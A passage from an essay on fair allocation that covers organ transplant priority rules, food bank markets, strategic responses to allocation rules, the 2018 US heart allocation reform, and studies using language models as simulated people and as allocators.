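A patient group pointed out the problem with the five-year limit in 2015, before the scheme began. It also argued that younger patients had not yet had the chance to live their lives. The developers had chosen five years because longer records were not readily available. Narayanan and colleagues explain that most groups of patients are expected to live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so the post-transplant half of the calculation hardly distinguishes between them. In practice, the score mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant.

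BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that, before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of about 40 days longer than those over 60, and that the gap had since grown to 156 days. The chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defended it by saying that it must prevent patients from dying on the list. Giving priority to older patients who are closer to death is consistent with that aim.

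Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies found the scheme saved more lives than the old system. The official figures are less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the proportion of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% in different periods under the scheme, compared with 10% to 11% before it. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

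The scheme also had a fault that almost nobody would defend as a value judgment. Its model predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise similar patients without cancer, and cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. The developers had estimated survival for the two groups from separate sets of patients, and they revised the model in 2022. Better data can correct an error like this, but NHS Blood and Transplant could not use longer records to decide whether to count five years or thirty.

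People also disagree about whether to measure benefit only in years of life gained. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asks for quality of life to count and for a review of how the score treats age. Including quality of life could have opposite effects, depending on how the score used it. Giving priority to people whose lives are hardest now would help a patient who is in pain every day. But counting each year gained as worth less if the patient will still be unwell would move many disabled people down the list.

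Public pressure can change priorities without agreement on how to measure benefit. In December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) attributes the change to pressure from doctors and families over children waiting five times longer than adults. People can support the change because children have more years to gain, because they have lived fewer years, or because their wait was too long.

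### Agreeing on a division without agreeing on a measure

This suggests a reply in defense of premise 7: people may agree on an allocation without agreeing on how to measure benefit. The fruit example partly supports this reply. Starting from an equal split of both fruits, Jones and Smith both gain if Smith gets all the avocados and Jones gets more than 6 but fewer than 12 grapefruits. They can agree to abandon the equal split without comparing their gains.

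They still have to choose a number between 6 and 12. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that maximises the product of the two people's gains, measured from what each would have if they failed to agree. It needs no comparison between them, because multiplying all of Jones's numbers by k multiplies every product by k and leaves the best division unchanged. But it depends on the starting point:

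- If they would otherwise split each fruit equally, the product is (100x − 600)(600 − 50x), which is largest when Jones has 9 grapefruits.
- If they would otherwise get nothing, the product is 100x(1,200 − 50x), which is largest when Jones has all 12.

If Jones owned all the fruit to begin with, Jones could give up the avocados without losing anything but would lose by giving up a single grapefruit. Agreement between the two people therefore avoids the question of how to compare them only if it is already settled what each was entitled to before they started talking.

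The Pittsburgh food charity faced a version of this problem because it had to decide how many votes each group should have before it could combine its stakeholders' rankings.

People agree more easily when every plausible measure favours the same person. The UK offers livers to "super-urgent" patients before it uses the benefit score, and few people would object to that. *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes* (Tesfatsion, 1985) examines a rule that extends this idea by meeting everyone's needs first and then dividing the rest equally. This could satisfy people who disagree about the value of different tastes, provided they agree on what counts as a need. It also assumes that everyone has an equal claim to the rest.

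### Paying with an artificial currency

A market seems to avoid comparison more completely. The allocator gives everyone a currency and lets them buy what they want, instead of measuring benefit. Dworkin defended this kind of arrangement as a theory of just distribution. Suppose Jones and Smith start with 12 poker chips each and every fruit costs one chip. Jones buys the 12 grapefruits, Smith buys the 12 avocados, and nothing is left over.

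The market divides the fruit without anyone having to compare Jones's and Smith's benefits, and neither would prefer the other's fruit. But Jones gets 1,200 milligrams of the vitamin and Smith gets 600, which is no more than Smith would have had from an equal split. If Smith's metabolism worsens so that each fruit provides only 20 milligrams, the market still divides the fruit the same way, and Smith gets 240.

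The market could also give each person 800 milligrams in the original problem, if Jones started with 8 chips and Smith with 16. After Smith's metabolism worsened, equal benefit would require 4 chips for Jones and 20 for Smith. Calculating those numbers requires the same comparison of vitamins that the market was supposed to avoid. Giving each person 12 chips also requires a judgement that neither has a stronger claim.

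Many formal tests of fairness measure benefit by how each person values the shares. A division is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's share, and proportional if each of n people receives at least 1/n of the total value, as that person sees it. When Smith gets 20 milligrams from each fruit, the division that 82% of people chose is not envy-free, because Jones would rather have Smith's 8 grapefruits than the 4 Jones receives.

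*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and AI language models judge divisions of this kind. Each question stated the dollar value of every item to the participant, and the tests left out need and merit. The models gave the same answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time, and were more likely than people to accept envy-free divisions as fair. A system that judges this way might divide an inheritance well, but in a food programme it could overlook the reason for giving one person more than another.

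The best-known use of an artificial currency is at Feeding America, which supplies donated food to more than 200 food banks across the United States. Until 2005, it offered them truckloads in turn, according to how many pounds of food each had received relative to the need in its area. A pound of potatoes counted the same as a pound of cereal. Feeding America then let food banks bid for truckloads with a currency called shares. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the new system, describes the change in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*.

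The bidding showed how differently food banks valued the same goods. One with plenty of produce from local farms had little use for more and could save its shares for cereal or pasta. Another could buy large amounts of produce cheaply. In a later analysis, Prendergast found that small food banks obtained 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones, and estimated that the new allocation made the food worth 21% more. The large food banks seem to have lost out by weight, but they had chosen to spend their shares on more expensive food.

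This is strong evidence that weight was a poor measure of benefit, but it does not show that a market can work without comparisons between people. Feeding America compares one city's poor with another's when it gives more shares to food banks with greater need, and it redistributes spent shares by the same formula. A high bid for a truckload of cereal shows that a food bank would give up a lot of other food to get it, but not that its clients are hungrier than those of a food bank that bid less.

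The estimated gain of 21% also depends on that formula, since adding up gains across food banks requires treating a share as worth the same to each of them. Clients have no shares, and the bids measure only what managers think the food is worth to the people they serve. A food bank that misjudges its clients will therefore bid for the wrong food, even if Feeding America distributes shares fairly.

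## When the allocation rule changes the people it is applied to

Even a measure of benefit that everyone accepts can become less accurate once an allocator uses it to decide who gets help. Premise 8, that the rule does not change the population, can fail because of false reports, as it did when officials altered records for Colombia's poverty index. It can also fail when every record is true. Suppose a transplant service gives priority to patients with a mechanical heart pump because they are usually the sickest.

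| What changes | Example | What an inspector would find |
|---|---|---|
| A false report | A hospital records a pump that the patient does not have | No pump |
| A real change made in order to qualify | A doctor fits a pump that the patient could do without | A pump, as recorded |
| Entry or exit | A hospital lists patients early, or removes those who are getting worse | Accurate records of a different group of patients |
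| A rule refitted to data it has altered | The service updates its formula using patients whom doctors treated with the old formula in mind | Accurate records in which pumps no longer indicate severe illness |

### Changing in order to qualify

Suppose an allocator gives 6 trees to anyone who harvests 4 or fewer. Someone who would normally harvest 7 can leave 3 standing, receive the 6 and finish with 10. An inspector counting the harvest would find 4 trees. Someone who would normally harvest 10 has no reason to cut back, because they would give up 6 trees to gain 6.

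Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In the model that *Strategic Classification* (2015) introduced, an institution publishes its rule, and people can then change their features at a cost. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) writes a person's result as

u = f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where x is the person's original features, x′ the features after any change, f(x′) what the rule then gives them and c(x, x′) the cost of changing. A person gains by changing when f(x′) − f(x) is greater than c(x, x′). For the person with 7 trees, the gain is 6 and the cost is 3.

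An allocator can make the rule stricter to discourage such changes. If the rule helps only people who harvest 1 tree or none, the person with 7 trees no longer gains by qualifying. But measures against manipulation can also burden the people the rule was meant to help. Someone who would otherwise harvest 4 trees now has to leave 3 standing to get help that the original rule would have given them while they harvested all 4.

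### Loans that harm the borrowers

A rule can also change people who don't try to influence it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that lends to two groups, one of which has lower credit scores on average. A borrower's score rises if they repay and falls if they default. One common fairness rule requires the bank to lend to the same proportion of each group.

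Suppose repaying raises a score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. The disadvantaged group has 100 people.

| Chance of repaying | Number of people | Expected change in score from a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +35 |
| 70% | 30 | +5 |
| 50% | 50 | −25 |

If the bank earns £1 from each loan that is repaid and loses £4 on each default, it profits only from people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Without the fairness rule, it lends to the first 20 people, and the group's average score rises by 7 points. If it also lent to the next 30, the average would rise by 8.5 points instead. But if the other group is much larger and the bank lends to 90% of it, the fairness rule requires 90 loans in this group. The average score then falls by 1.5 points, so the group ends up worse off than if it had received no loans.

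Liu and colleagues proved that lending to each group at the same rate can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. A second fairness rule, under which the bank lends to the same proportion of the people in each group who would repay, can also have any of these effects, though in some cases only the first rule lowers the average. Under a mild assumption, a bank that simply maximises profit never lowers the average, because it stops lending before loans start to hurt borrowers. Tests with American credit scores from 2003 agreed with these predictions.

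These results don't make profit a better guide than fairness, because the disadvantaged group in the example does best with 50 loans, which is more than the bank would choose. Liu and colleagues suggest aiming directly at the group's improvement when the effects of lending are known. They also found that the fairness rules are less likely to do harm when the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay.

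Their model covers one round of lending, assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average, and requires the bank to know how a loan affects people with each score. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) replaces that knowledge with data on what happened to earlier borrowers, which takes a bank time to collect.

Worst-off-first would do even more damage here if the bank took it to mean lending to people with the lowest scores first. Those loans would lower the borrowers' scores by 25 points on average. A grant would not have this effect, because nobody can default on it. Results from a game that distributes trees or coins are therefore weak evidence about how to distribute loans, or anything else that can leave the recipient worse off.

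### Refitting a rule to its own effects

An allocator may try to keep up with such changes by updating its rule whenever new data arrive. *Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses this situation, in which the population depends on the rule. D(θ) denotes the population that results from using rule θ.

Suppose 40 of 100 heart patients urgently need a transplant. A transplant service can identify them by blood tests or by whether they have a heart pump. It begins with blood tests, which miss 5 urgent patients and wrongly select 15 others, making 20 mistakes. At this stage, doctors fit pumps only for medical reasons, to 35 of the urgent patients and 5 of the others. Using pumps to select patients would have led to only 10 mistakes, so the service switches to pumps.

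Doctors then fit pumps to 15 more patients who are not urgent, and the pump rule makes 25 mistakes. The service considers switching back to the tests. But pumps improve blood flow, which makes some urgent patients look healthier in the tests. The tests would now make 30 mistakes, so the service keeps the pump rule.

| Rule in use when the service collected the data | Mistakes if it selects by pumps | Mistakes if it selects by blood tests |
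|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | 10 | 20 |
| Pumps | 25 | 30 |

The pump rule is stable, because refitting it to the data it produces leads to the same rule again. But the service made fewer mistakes when it used blood tests (20 against 25), so blood tests are the better rule once doctors' responses count. If Risk(θ, D) is the number of mistakes that rule θ makes in population D, the two definitions are:

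- A stable rule θₛ has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θₛ)), where every rule faces the population that θₛ produced.
- The best rule has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)), where each rule faces the population that it would produce itself.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that neither property implies the other in general, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable rule can be far from the best one. Repeated refitting may also never settle on one rule. For example, if pumps had no effect on the blood tests, the tests would still make 20 mistakes in the second period, and the service would keep switching between the two rules. *Performative Prediction* proves that repeated refitting converges when the population responds weakly enough to changes in the rule and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

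The service in this example went wrong by checking only which rule best fitted the latest data. It could have discovered its mistake by comparing its results in the two periods.

### The 2018 reform of heart allocation in the United States

Doctors and hospitals responded similarly to a real rule meant to put the sickest patients first. In October 2018, the United States replaced its three priority tiers for adult heart transplants with six. *Transplant Center Practices and the Survival Benefit of Organ Transplantation* (Parker, 2021) explains that the old top tier had grouped together patients with very different risks. The reform split that tier into three and required stricter evidence of cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs. It also gave patients in the top two tiers access to hearts from up to 500 nautical miles away in the first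 round of offers, compared with 250 for patients in the third.

A patient's tier still depended partly on treatment. Patients could qualify for the first tier with ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, and for the second with a balloon pump, which doctors place in the main artery to help the heart. Patients who were stable with a long-term implanted pump usually went into the fourth.

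Doctors already seemed to be adapting treatment to the rules. One doctor's account in *gaming waiting list for heart transplant* (2016) describes a complication of heart catheters that was almost unknown among waiting patients until catheters counted towards priority. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study of 12,726 patients without cardiogenic shock, listed between 2010 and 2015. Hospitals gave 12% of them intensive treatment that qualified them for the top tier, but the share ranged from 0% to 68% across hospitals and was highest in the three largest urban areas.

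After the heart allocation reform, over 25% of new patients entered the top two tiers, whereas about 6% would have if treatment had stayed the same. Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, detected the shift in data from the first few months. Ran, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, followed it for longer, comparing 4,472 patients listed before the reform with 4,498 listed after it. They estimated what would have happened without a change in treatment by sorting the earlier patients into the new tiers.

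| Reason for entering the top two tiers | Earlier patients who would have qualified | Patients listed after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon pump | 99 | 462 |
| ECMO | 75 | 112 |
| Faulty long-term pump | 32 | 25 |
| Other mechanical support | 107 | 139 |
| Exception request | 0 | 406 |
| Total | 313 (7%) | 1,144 (25%) |

In an exception request, a hospital argues that a patient who does not meet the standard criteria is as urgent as those who do. The table shows zero partly because the researchers assigned all 91 requests for the earlier patients to the third tier. Even if all 91 had belonged in the top two tiers, the expected share would have risen only to 9%.

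The patients had changed little. Their average blood flow was almost the same, and the proportion with severe functional impairment rose by about 3 percentage points. In *Distribution of High-Urgency Listing and Regional Variation*, Cascino, Skeans and colleagues (2020) also found that high-urgency listings had increased, but they give a lower figure for the top two tiers, 13.4% of all listings, so the size of the shift depends on which listings researchers count.

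According to Physician's Weekly, the use of temporary pumps for patients with severe heart failure and shock rose in American transplant centres but stayed at about 24% in other cardiac intensive care units. This difference makes it more likely that the reform caused the rise, although the comparison group had only 136 admissions.

Almost every transplant centre responded, but to very different degrees. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, Ran and colleagues found that 91 of 96 centres put significantly more patients in the top two tiers than expected. The proportion ranged from 7.6% at one centre to 62.4% at another. The response was stronger in the second half of the study period, so it was not a brief reaction to a new system.

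Hospitals can also change who is on the list. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving priority for waiting time encourages hospitals to list patients early. Regulators also judge hospitals partly by how many patients die on the list or after a transplant, which gives hospitals a reason to turn away risky patients or remove those who are deteriorating. Between 2010 and 2024, about 20% of listed patients left the list alive without a transplant. Hospitals recorded more than a third of these patients as too sick and nearly a third simply as "Other", so we cannot tell from the records how many removals served the hospital more than the patient.

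### Gaming or advocacy

Khazanie and Drazner (2019), in *The Blurred Line Between Gaming and Patient Advocacy*, ask how doctors should weigh one patient's benefit against the greater good of everyone waiting. The transplant network's ethics committee had partly answered this question in 2018. As Parker quotes it, the committee understood doctors' duty to do all they can for their patients, but said that starting or continuing a treatment solely to raise a patient's priority was "not ethically supported by the transplant system". A doctor writing for KPBS (2016) gave the main reason. The transplant list is zero-sum, so moving one patient up moves others down, whereas a lie told to save a life in other circumstances may harm nobody else.

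The case for advocacy is that the official criteria miss some urgent patients. Researchers had not validated the new requirements for blood flow, which may have been too strict. Anagnostides and colleagues, who recommend rules that are harder to manipulate, acknowledge that an experienced doctor may see danger that no tier captures. Competition is another reason, because once other hospitals use balloon pumps to move their patients up, a doctor who refuses leaves their own patients further behind. If every hospital does it, patients may end up in much the same order, but more of them face the risks of a pump, which include bleeding and poor blood supply to the abdominal organs.

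Ran and colleagues acknowledge that registry data cannot reveal a doctor's motives, but the data can show how ill the patients were. *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution* used a score that predicts a patient's risk of dying without a transplant. In the second tier, 41% of patients with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 19% of those who met the standard criteria. In the first tier, the figures were 33% and 2%. Many exceptions therefore went to patients at relatively low risk, but most went to patients who scored 40 or higher.

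*Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* also found that patients with exceptions in the top two tiers died less often than other patients in those tiers. Their death rate was still much closer to that of the top tiers than the lower ones, so the lower tiers would have fit them worse. Both gaming and advocacy probably contributed to the rise in exceptions. How much each contributed matters for designing a better rule, because stricter review would exclude some patients who urgently need a heart along with those who do not.

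### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

The reform seems to have helped patients despite these responses. Parker reports that 137 patients listed before the reform died on the waiting list within 90 days, compared with 68 of those listed afterwards. The proportion who received a transplant in that time rose from 34% to 50%.

These figures include newly listed patients in every tier. That matters because if hospitals move healthier patients into the top tiers, the death rate there falls even if nobody lives longer. Such moves may explain part of the result in *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*, which found that deaths among high-urgency patients not on ECMO fell from 19% to 7% while the use of balloon pumps rose from 12% to 42%. Survival three years after a transplant was almost unchanged, at 86% before the reform and 85% after.

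Even the figures for all new patients do not isolate the effect of the tiers. The reform also changed how far hearts could travel, and faster transplants meant new patients spent less time at risk of dying on the list. Some people who were already waiting may have been left worse off. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* (Quader, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports concerns about longer waits for stable patients with long-term pumps. It also found that the average time a heart spent without blood supply rose from 3.0 to 3.4 hours. According to Baylor Scott & White Health's *new heart allocation system both improves and challenges the process*, national data showed no significant change in overall deaths on the waiting list.

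Parker concludes that the reform improved on the old system but is limited by its dependence on treatments. A comparison with liver transplants supports this. Until 2002, the United States ranked liver patients partly by the treatment they were receiving. It then switched to a score based on objective medical measurements. Parker reports that the change ended unnecessary stays in intensive care and probably saved thousands of lives.

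### New rules and new scores

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the American rules, has continued to revise the heart tiers. OPTN (2025) scheduled new device requirements for the second tier to take effect on 17 September 2025. In a June 2025 notice, OPTN set out a plan to raise patients' priority the longer they have a long-term pump, because the risk of stroke, infection and bleeding grows with time. This could also weaken the incentive to choose a balloon pump, since a long-term pump would no longer leave a patient in a low tier indefinitely.

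Exceptions remain a problem. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that they have grown to about 30–40% of listings and that reviewers approve over 95% of requests. Many patients receive a heart before anyone has reviewed their request, and a later version of the study, *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, recommends reviewing requests first. A national board already does this for liver transplants, and approval rates there fell without affecting deaths on the waiting list. In December 2025, OPTN's heart committee was planning changes to its exception policy and review boards.

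A larger change would replace the tiers with a points score. OPTN began work on this in 2022, and its *Update on Continuous Distribution of Hearts* (2024) describes a single score that combines several characteristics of the patient and the donor. Under such a score, a small change in treatment would not necessarily move a patient past everyone in the tier below. But Anagnostides and colleagues point out that doctors could still gain by changing anything that earns points. They recommend relying more on features that are hard to manipulate and auditing a random sample of cases, with penalties when a hospital cannot justify using a device.

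The US-CRS, the risk score used in the study of exceptions, is one candidate for measuring urgency. According to Cardiovascular Business, its designers left out blood flow measurements because hospitals could make these look worse by adjusting a patient's drugs or measuring differently. Omitting them may make the score less accurate for patients whose doctors measure honestly, but more accurate once hospitals know that it determines priority. *Evaluation of the OPTN Six-Status Heart Allocation System* finds that the current tiers underestimate the danger to the most critically ill, and proposes another risk model.

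Any model trained on patients listed since 2018 uses data that the tiers have already altered. Suppose that, in these data, patients with balloon pumps rarely die while waiting. Some survived because they were never very ill, and others because the pump raised their priority and they received a heart within days. A formula that treated all of them as low-risk would endanger the patients who need a balloon pump. Its designers could reduce this problem by also using older records, or by modelling why each patient received a pump.

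### When a response defeats the principle

An allocation rule can change behaviour and still work as intended. If a hospital gives a balloon pump to a patient in shock who would previously have gone without one, and the patient lives long enough to receive a heart, the change is consistent with "sickest first". It works against that principle if the hospital gives the pump to a stable patient, who then moves ahead of someone closer to death.

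A harder case is a doctor who withholds a good treatment so that a patient stays ill enough to qualify for a heart transplant. The patient really is among the sickest when a heart arrives, so the allocator applies the principle correctly. Similarly, the person who left 3 trees standing really did harvest only 4. In both cases the rule helped create the need it was then used to meet. An allocator will miss this if it looks only at people's positions at the moment of division.

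Some rules are meant to change behaviour. Anagnostides and colleagues describe a survey in which the transplant community gave 13.9% of the weight in heart allocation to whether a patient had once been a living donor of another organ. Past donation doesn't show how urgently someone needs a heart. The main reason to reward it is that doing so may persuade more people to donate.

A principle that puts the worst-off first should be judged by how well they do under the rule once everyone has responded to it, compared with other rules the allocator could use. On this measure, the heart reform was probably better than the system it replaced, even though many hospitals worked around it. A score that depends less on treatment may be better still, which would be a reason to change the proxy and keep the principle. The principle itself is in doubt only if people can easily change how they score on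 every usable measure of need. The allocator would then do better with a rule that needs less information, such as a lottery.

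## Evidence that could bridge the gap

An allocator needs evidence from more than a single game to judge a rule by how people fare once they have responded to it. It needs to know which causes of the game's result also operate in the target system, and what other factors affect the result there.

A housing office might consider worst-off-first because of the tree game. Players behind the veil may have favored the principle because they did not know their fields, the description mentioned the "most disadvantaged", and the only alternative sent all the help to players who were already doing well. Housing applicants usually have a fair idea of where they stand, and the office has many alternatives, so only the appealing description carries over easily. The office also has to deal with applicants who can lie, officials with their own interests, and people who can adapt to the rule over the years.

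### Reweighting a result for different people

In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, Pearl and Bareinboim give a formal method for deciding when researchers may use an experiment in one population to predict an effect in another, where they can only observe. In the simplest case, the populations differ only in their mix of people, and the prediction is a weighted average:

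effect in the target = sum over groups of (effect in that group in the experiment × that group's share of the target)

Suppose 80% of the participants in a veil game are under 40, compared with 30% of the people the housing office serves. The table shows invented figures for the share who choose worst-off-first.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Average in the game | Prediction for the housing office |
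|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who know their position | 60% | 40% | 56% | 46% |
| Participants behind the veil | 80% | 50% | 74% | 59% |
| Effect of the veil | 20 points | 10 points | 18 points | 13 points |

The prediction of 46% is 0.3 × 60% plus 0.7 × 40%. People who know their position are the better guide for the office, and among them a majority in the game becomes a minority.

This prediction is right only if people of the same age would choose alike in both settings. If the office's clients are also poorer than the players, and poverty affects the choice, the office has to reweight by income too. It also cannot reweight for groups missing from the game. If nobody over 80 took part, the office has no figure for how they would choose to multiply by their share of the population.

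Pearl and Bareinboim use selection diagrams to keep track of such differences. Researchers draw arrows from causes to effects and mark where the two populations may differ. They can then work out, before collecting any data, whether the effect in the target population can be calculated from the experiment and observations of that population. Sometimes it can't, and *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives examples of diagrams that rule out any transfer.

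Reweighting also cannot account for something that never happened in the experiment. Suppose a game's allocator helped the right person 100% of the time, for both younger and older participants, because nobody could lie about their position. Reweighting the results by age would still give 100%, so the office would predict that it will always find the worst-off applicants, even if a third of its applicants hide part of their income.

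The office can still use the game if it gets the missing information elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim's method also identifies which findings researchers need from each population and how to combine them. An audit might show, for instance, that the office picks out the worst-off applicant 70% of the time. In the earlier example with four people and 6 trees, giving everything to the person who seemed worst off beat equal shares only if the allocator was right more than 75% of the time, so 70% would not be good enough.

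### Richer games

Experimenters can supply some of the missing information by adding features the original game left out, ideally one at a time. One version of the tree game could let players report their own harvests, and another could let them choose a guaranteed floor. If a single version made both changes and support for worst-off-first fell, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

Features can also interact. If lying is rare in a group of four but common in an anonymous group of forty, a test of lying in small groups would miss the problem. But testing every combination of seven features, each present or absent, would take 128 versions. With 200 participants in each, about as many as in the smaller versions of the tree game, the tests would require 25,600 people.

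In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) used a cheaper approach to study strategic behaviour. They defined a family of 883,320 games by combining features such as the range of choices and the size of the bonus, drew 1,500 of them at random, and had 4,500 people play one game each. Because they drew the games at random, their average results apply to the whole family, but not necessarily to games outside it. For example, if no game in the family lets players lie, drawing more games from it will not show what effect lying has.

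Experimenters can also pay participants to exploit the rule. A player in an 11-minute game has little time to look for weaknesses, while people who live under a welfare rule can study it for years and share what they learn. The experimenters would give players the full rule, let them practise and talk to one another, and pay them for any help they obtained that should have gone to somebody else. If well-paid experts fail, ordinary applicants will probably fail too, but if the experts succeed, the office still has to find out how many applicants would do the same.

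### Simulated people

Simulated players cost much less than real ones and can play under a rule for thousands of rounds, so researchers can use them to explore premises 3, 5 and 8, which involve large groups or long periods. Tacchetti and colleagues give several reasons why the results may be misleading.

Simulated players learn to imitate people from data on how people behaved under old rules, so they may imitate people poorly when a new rule creates situations those people never faced. The designer needs a good model of people to find a good rule, but needs data from people living under that rule to build the model. One way around this is to alternate between modelling people and designing rules. Researchers collected votes from people playing under a random rule, trained simulated players on them, designed a better rule for those players, tested it on new people, and repeated the process.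 After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by hand. This method is sensible for a game with coins, but a housing office could hardly test a series of early rules on real families.

Imitation also fails when a whole group moves from one stable pattern of behaviour to another. Tacchetti and colleagues mention telephones, which spread suddenly once enough people had them. Lying could spread in the same way. Suppose 10% of a town's applicants lie for reasons of their own, and the rest lie only if more than 30% of the others do. Lying stays at 10% until a new rule tempts another 25% to start. The total then reaches 35%, and everyone else follows. Most applicants are honest in the records from before the change, so players trained on those records would stay honest too.

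Another approach is to infer what people want and assume they pursue it. In principle, this can predict how they would respond to a new rule. But data from a population whose behavior has settled contain few examples of people trying something else, which makes their aims hard to identify.

Finally, real people may try to manipulate the system. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that a determined participant might disrupt a rule that worked well in simulation, and that people who know their behaviour will train the system may behave differently to influence it. They describe this field of research as largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

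### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave, so they might do better in unfamiliar situations than players trained on one game. Manning and Horton's study is the most encouraging test of this. They began with a game in which two people each request an amount of money and get a bonus for requesting exactly one unit less than the other. They gave the model instructions describing different depths of strategic reasoning and found the mixture of instructions that best matched fewer than 200 human choices. They then checked the mixture on other versions of the game before using it to predict play in 1,500 new games.

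In the average new game, these simulated players assigned about 1.5 times as much probability to the choices people actually made as the same model did without the instructions, and 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theoretic equilibrium did. Instructions with no basis in theory, such as personality types, sometimes matched people in one game but failed in others. For example, Manning and Horton note that telling a model to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 could match what people give away from $20, but makes no sense when they have only $5. A sharing principle that fits one game can fail elsewhere for a similar reason.

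These predictions covered people's first moves, so they don't show what people do after years under a rule. The games were also about strategy, and results on fairness are weaker. Han and colleagues gave language models the same 1,500 questions that 150 people had answered about dividing ten items among four people. The models agreed with people most when a share was very small or very large, which is also when people agree most with one another. The models were worse at predicting disputed cases, where an allocator most needs to know what people think. More advanced models did no better. People sometimes gave up a better share to benefit someone else, but the models almost never did. When Han and colleagues trained two models further on the human answers, one mostly learned to give the most common answer, and the other became much less accurate on some questions.

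A designer who relies on groups of AI agents may also underestimate conflict and expect too few deadlocks. In the repeat of the student income experiments by Deck and colleagues, 9% of the AI groups failed to agree on a principle, compared with 21% of the human groups, and the AI agents' individual rankings moved much closer to their group's choice.

Deck and colleagues also cite two large attempts to repeat published experiments with language models. These reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 68% of the interactions, which are cases where one effect depends on another factor. This weakness is serious here because whether a result carries over depends largely on interactions. A model could correctly predict that the veil increases support for worst-off-first on average but miss the cases where it doesn't.

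### Language models as allocators

A language model can also be the allocator. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models hand out tasks to 12 recipients over about 100 rounds. Giving tasks to the most capable recipients produced more correct answers for the cost, while spreading them out made the distribution more equal. The score multiplied the return on cost by one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got.

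The best model scored 30.1. A simple rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest scored 36.5, and a rule that favoured recipients with the highest returns scored 31.2. Random allocation scored 27.6, higher than 15 of the 20 models. The benchmark is more useful for detecting poor allocation than for choosing a principle, since two nearly opposite rules both beat every model. The recipients were also smaller language models rather than people, and their "welfare" was the number of tasks they received.

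The models' scores changed easily when their instructions did, which is the result most relevant to real systems. Promising a reward for equality or threatening a penalty for inequality raised the equality part of the score by 0.08 on average. DeepSeek-V3, the top-scoring model, fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it had to explain each choice in a single sentence. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may allocate better. But an agency that tests a principle with one model and one set of instructions should retest the principle whenever either changes.

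### Trials in the target system

The safest way to try a new rule on real cases is to run it in parallel with the old one. The office calculates who would get help under the new rule but continues to follow the old one. Suppose each rule selects 100 households and 80 are the same. The office can then visit the 40 households selected by only one rule and compare the 20 from each to see which group is in greater need. This can reveal missing records, groups the new rule overlooks, and measures of need that favour different people, so it tests premises 6 and 7 and part of premise 4. It cannot test premises 5 and 8, because applicants have no reason to lie or change their lives in response to a rule that doesn't affect whether they get help.

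The office has to put the rule into effect to observe those responses. It could do so in stages, for example by introducing the rule every six months in another ten of its 40 branches, chosen at random. Branches still waiting would serve as a comparison. According to *An Introduction to the "Handbook of Field Experiments"*, random assignment ensures that unobserved differences between places do not determine which get the new rule first. The 2018 heart reform lacked such a comparison because it applied to the whole country at once.

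Staged introduction has two drawbacks. Applicants at branches that don't yet have the rule may start adapting before it reaches them. The comparison also ends once every branch has the rule, which may be too soon to detect a response as slow as the effect of taxes on people's careers.

Another problem is that the rule may affect people it does not apply to. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers* defines these effects, called spillovers, as cases where one unit's treatment affects another. Suppose 1,000 families in a town want 100 flats, and the office randomly gives half of them extra priority. Those 500 families get 80 flats and the others get 20.

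| | Families with extra priority | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Trial that gives half the families priority | 16% get a flat | 4% get a flat |
| Town that gives every family priority | 10% get a flat | No such families |
| Town that gives no family priority | No such families | 10% get a flat |

Priority raises a family's chances only by lowering those of other families, so the fourfold gain that the first row seems to show disappears when everyone has priority. To discover this, the office has to compare whole towns instead of families in the same town.

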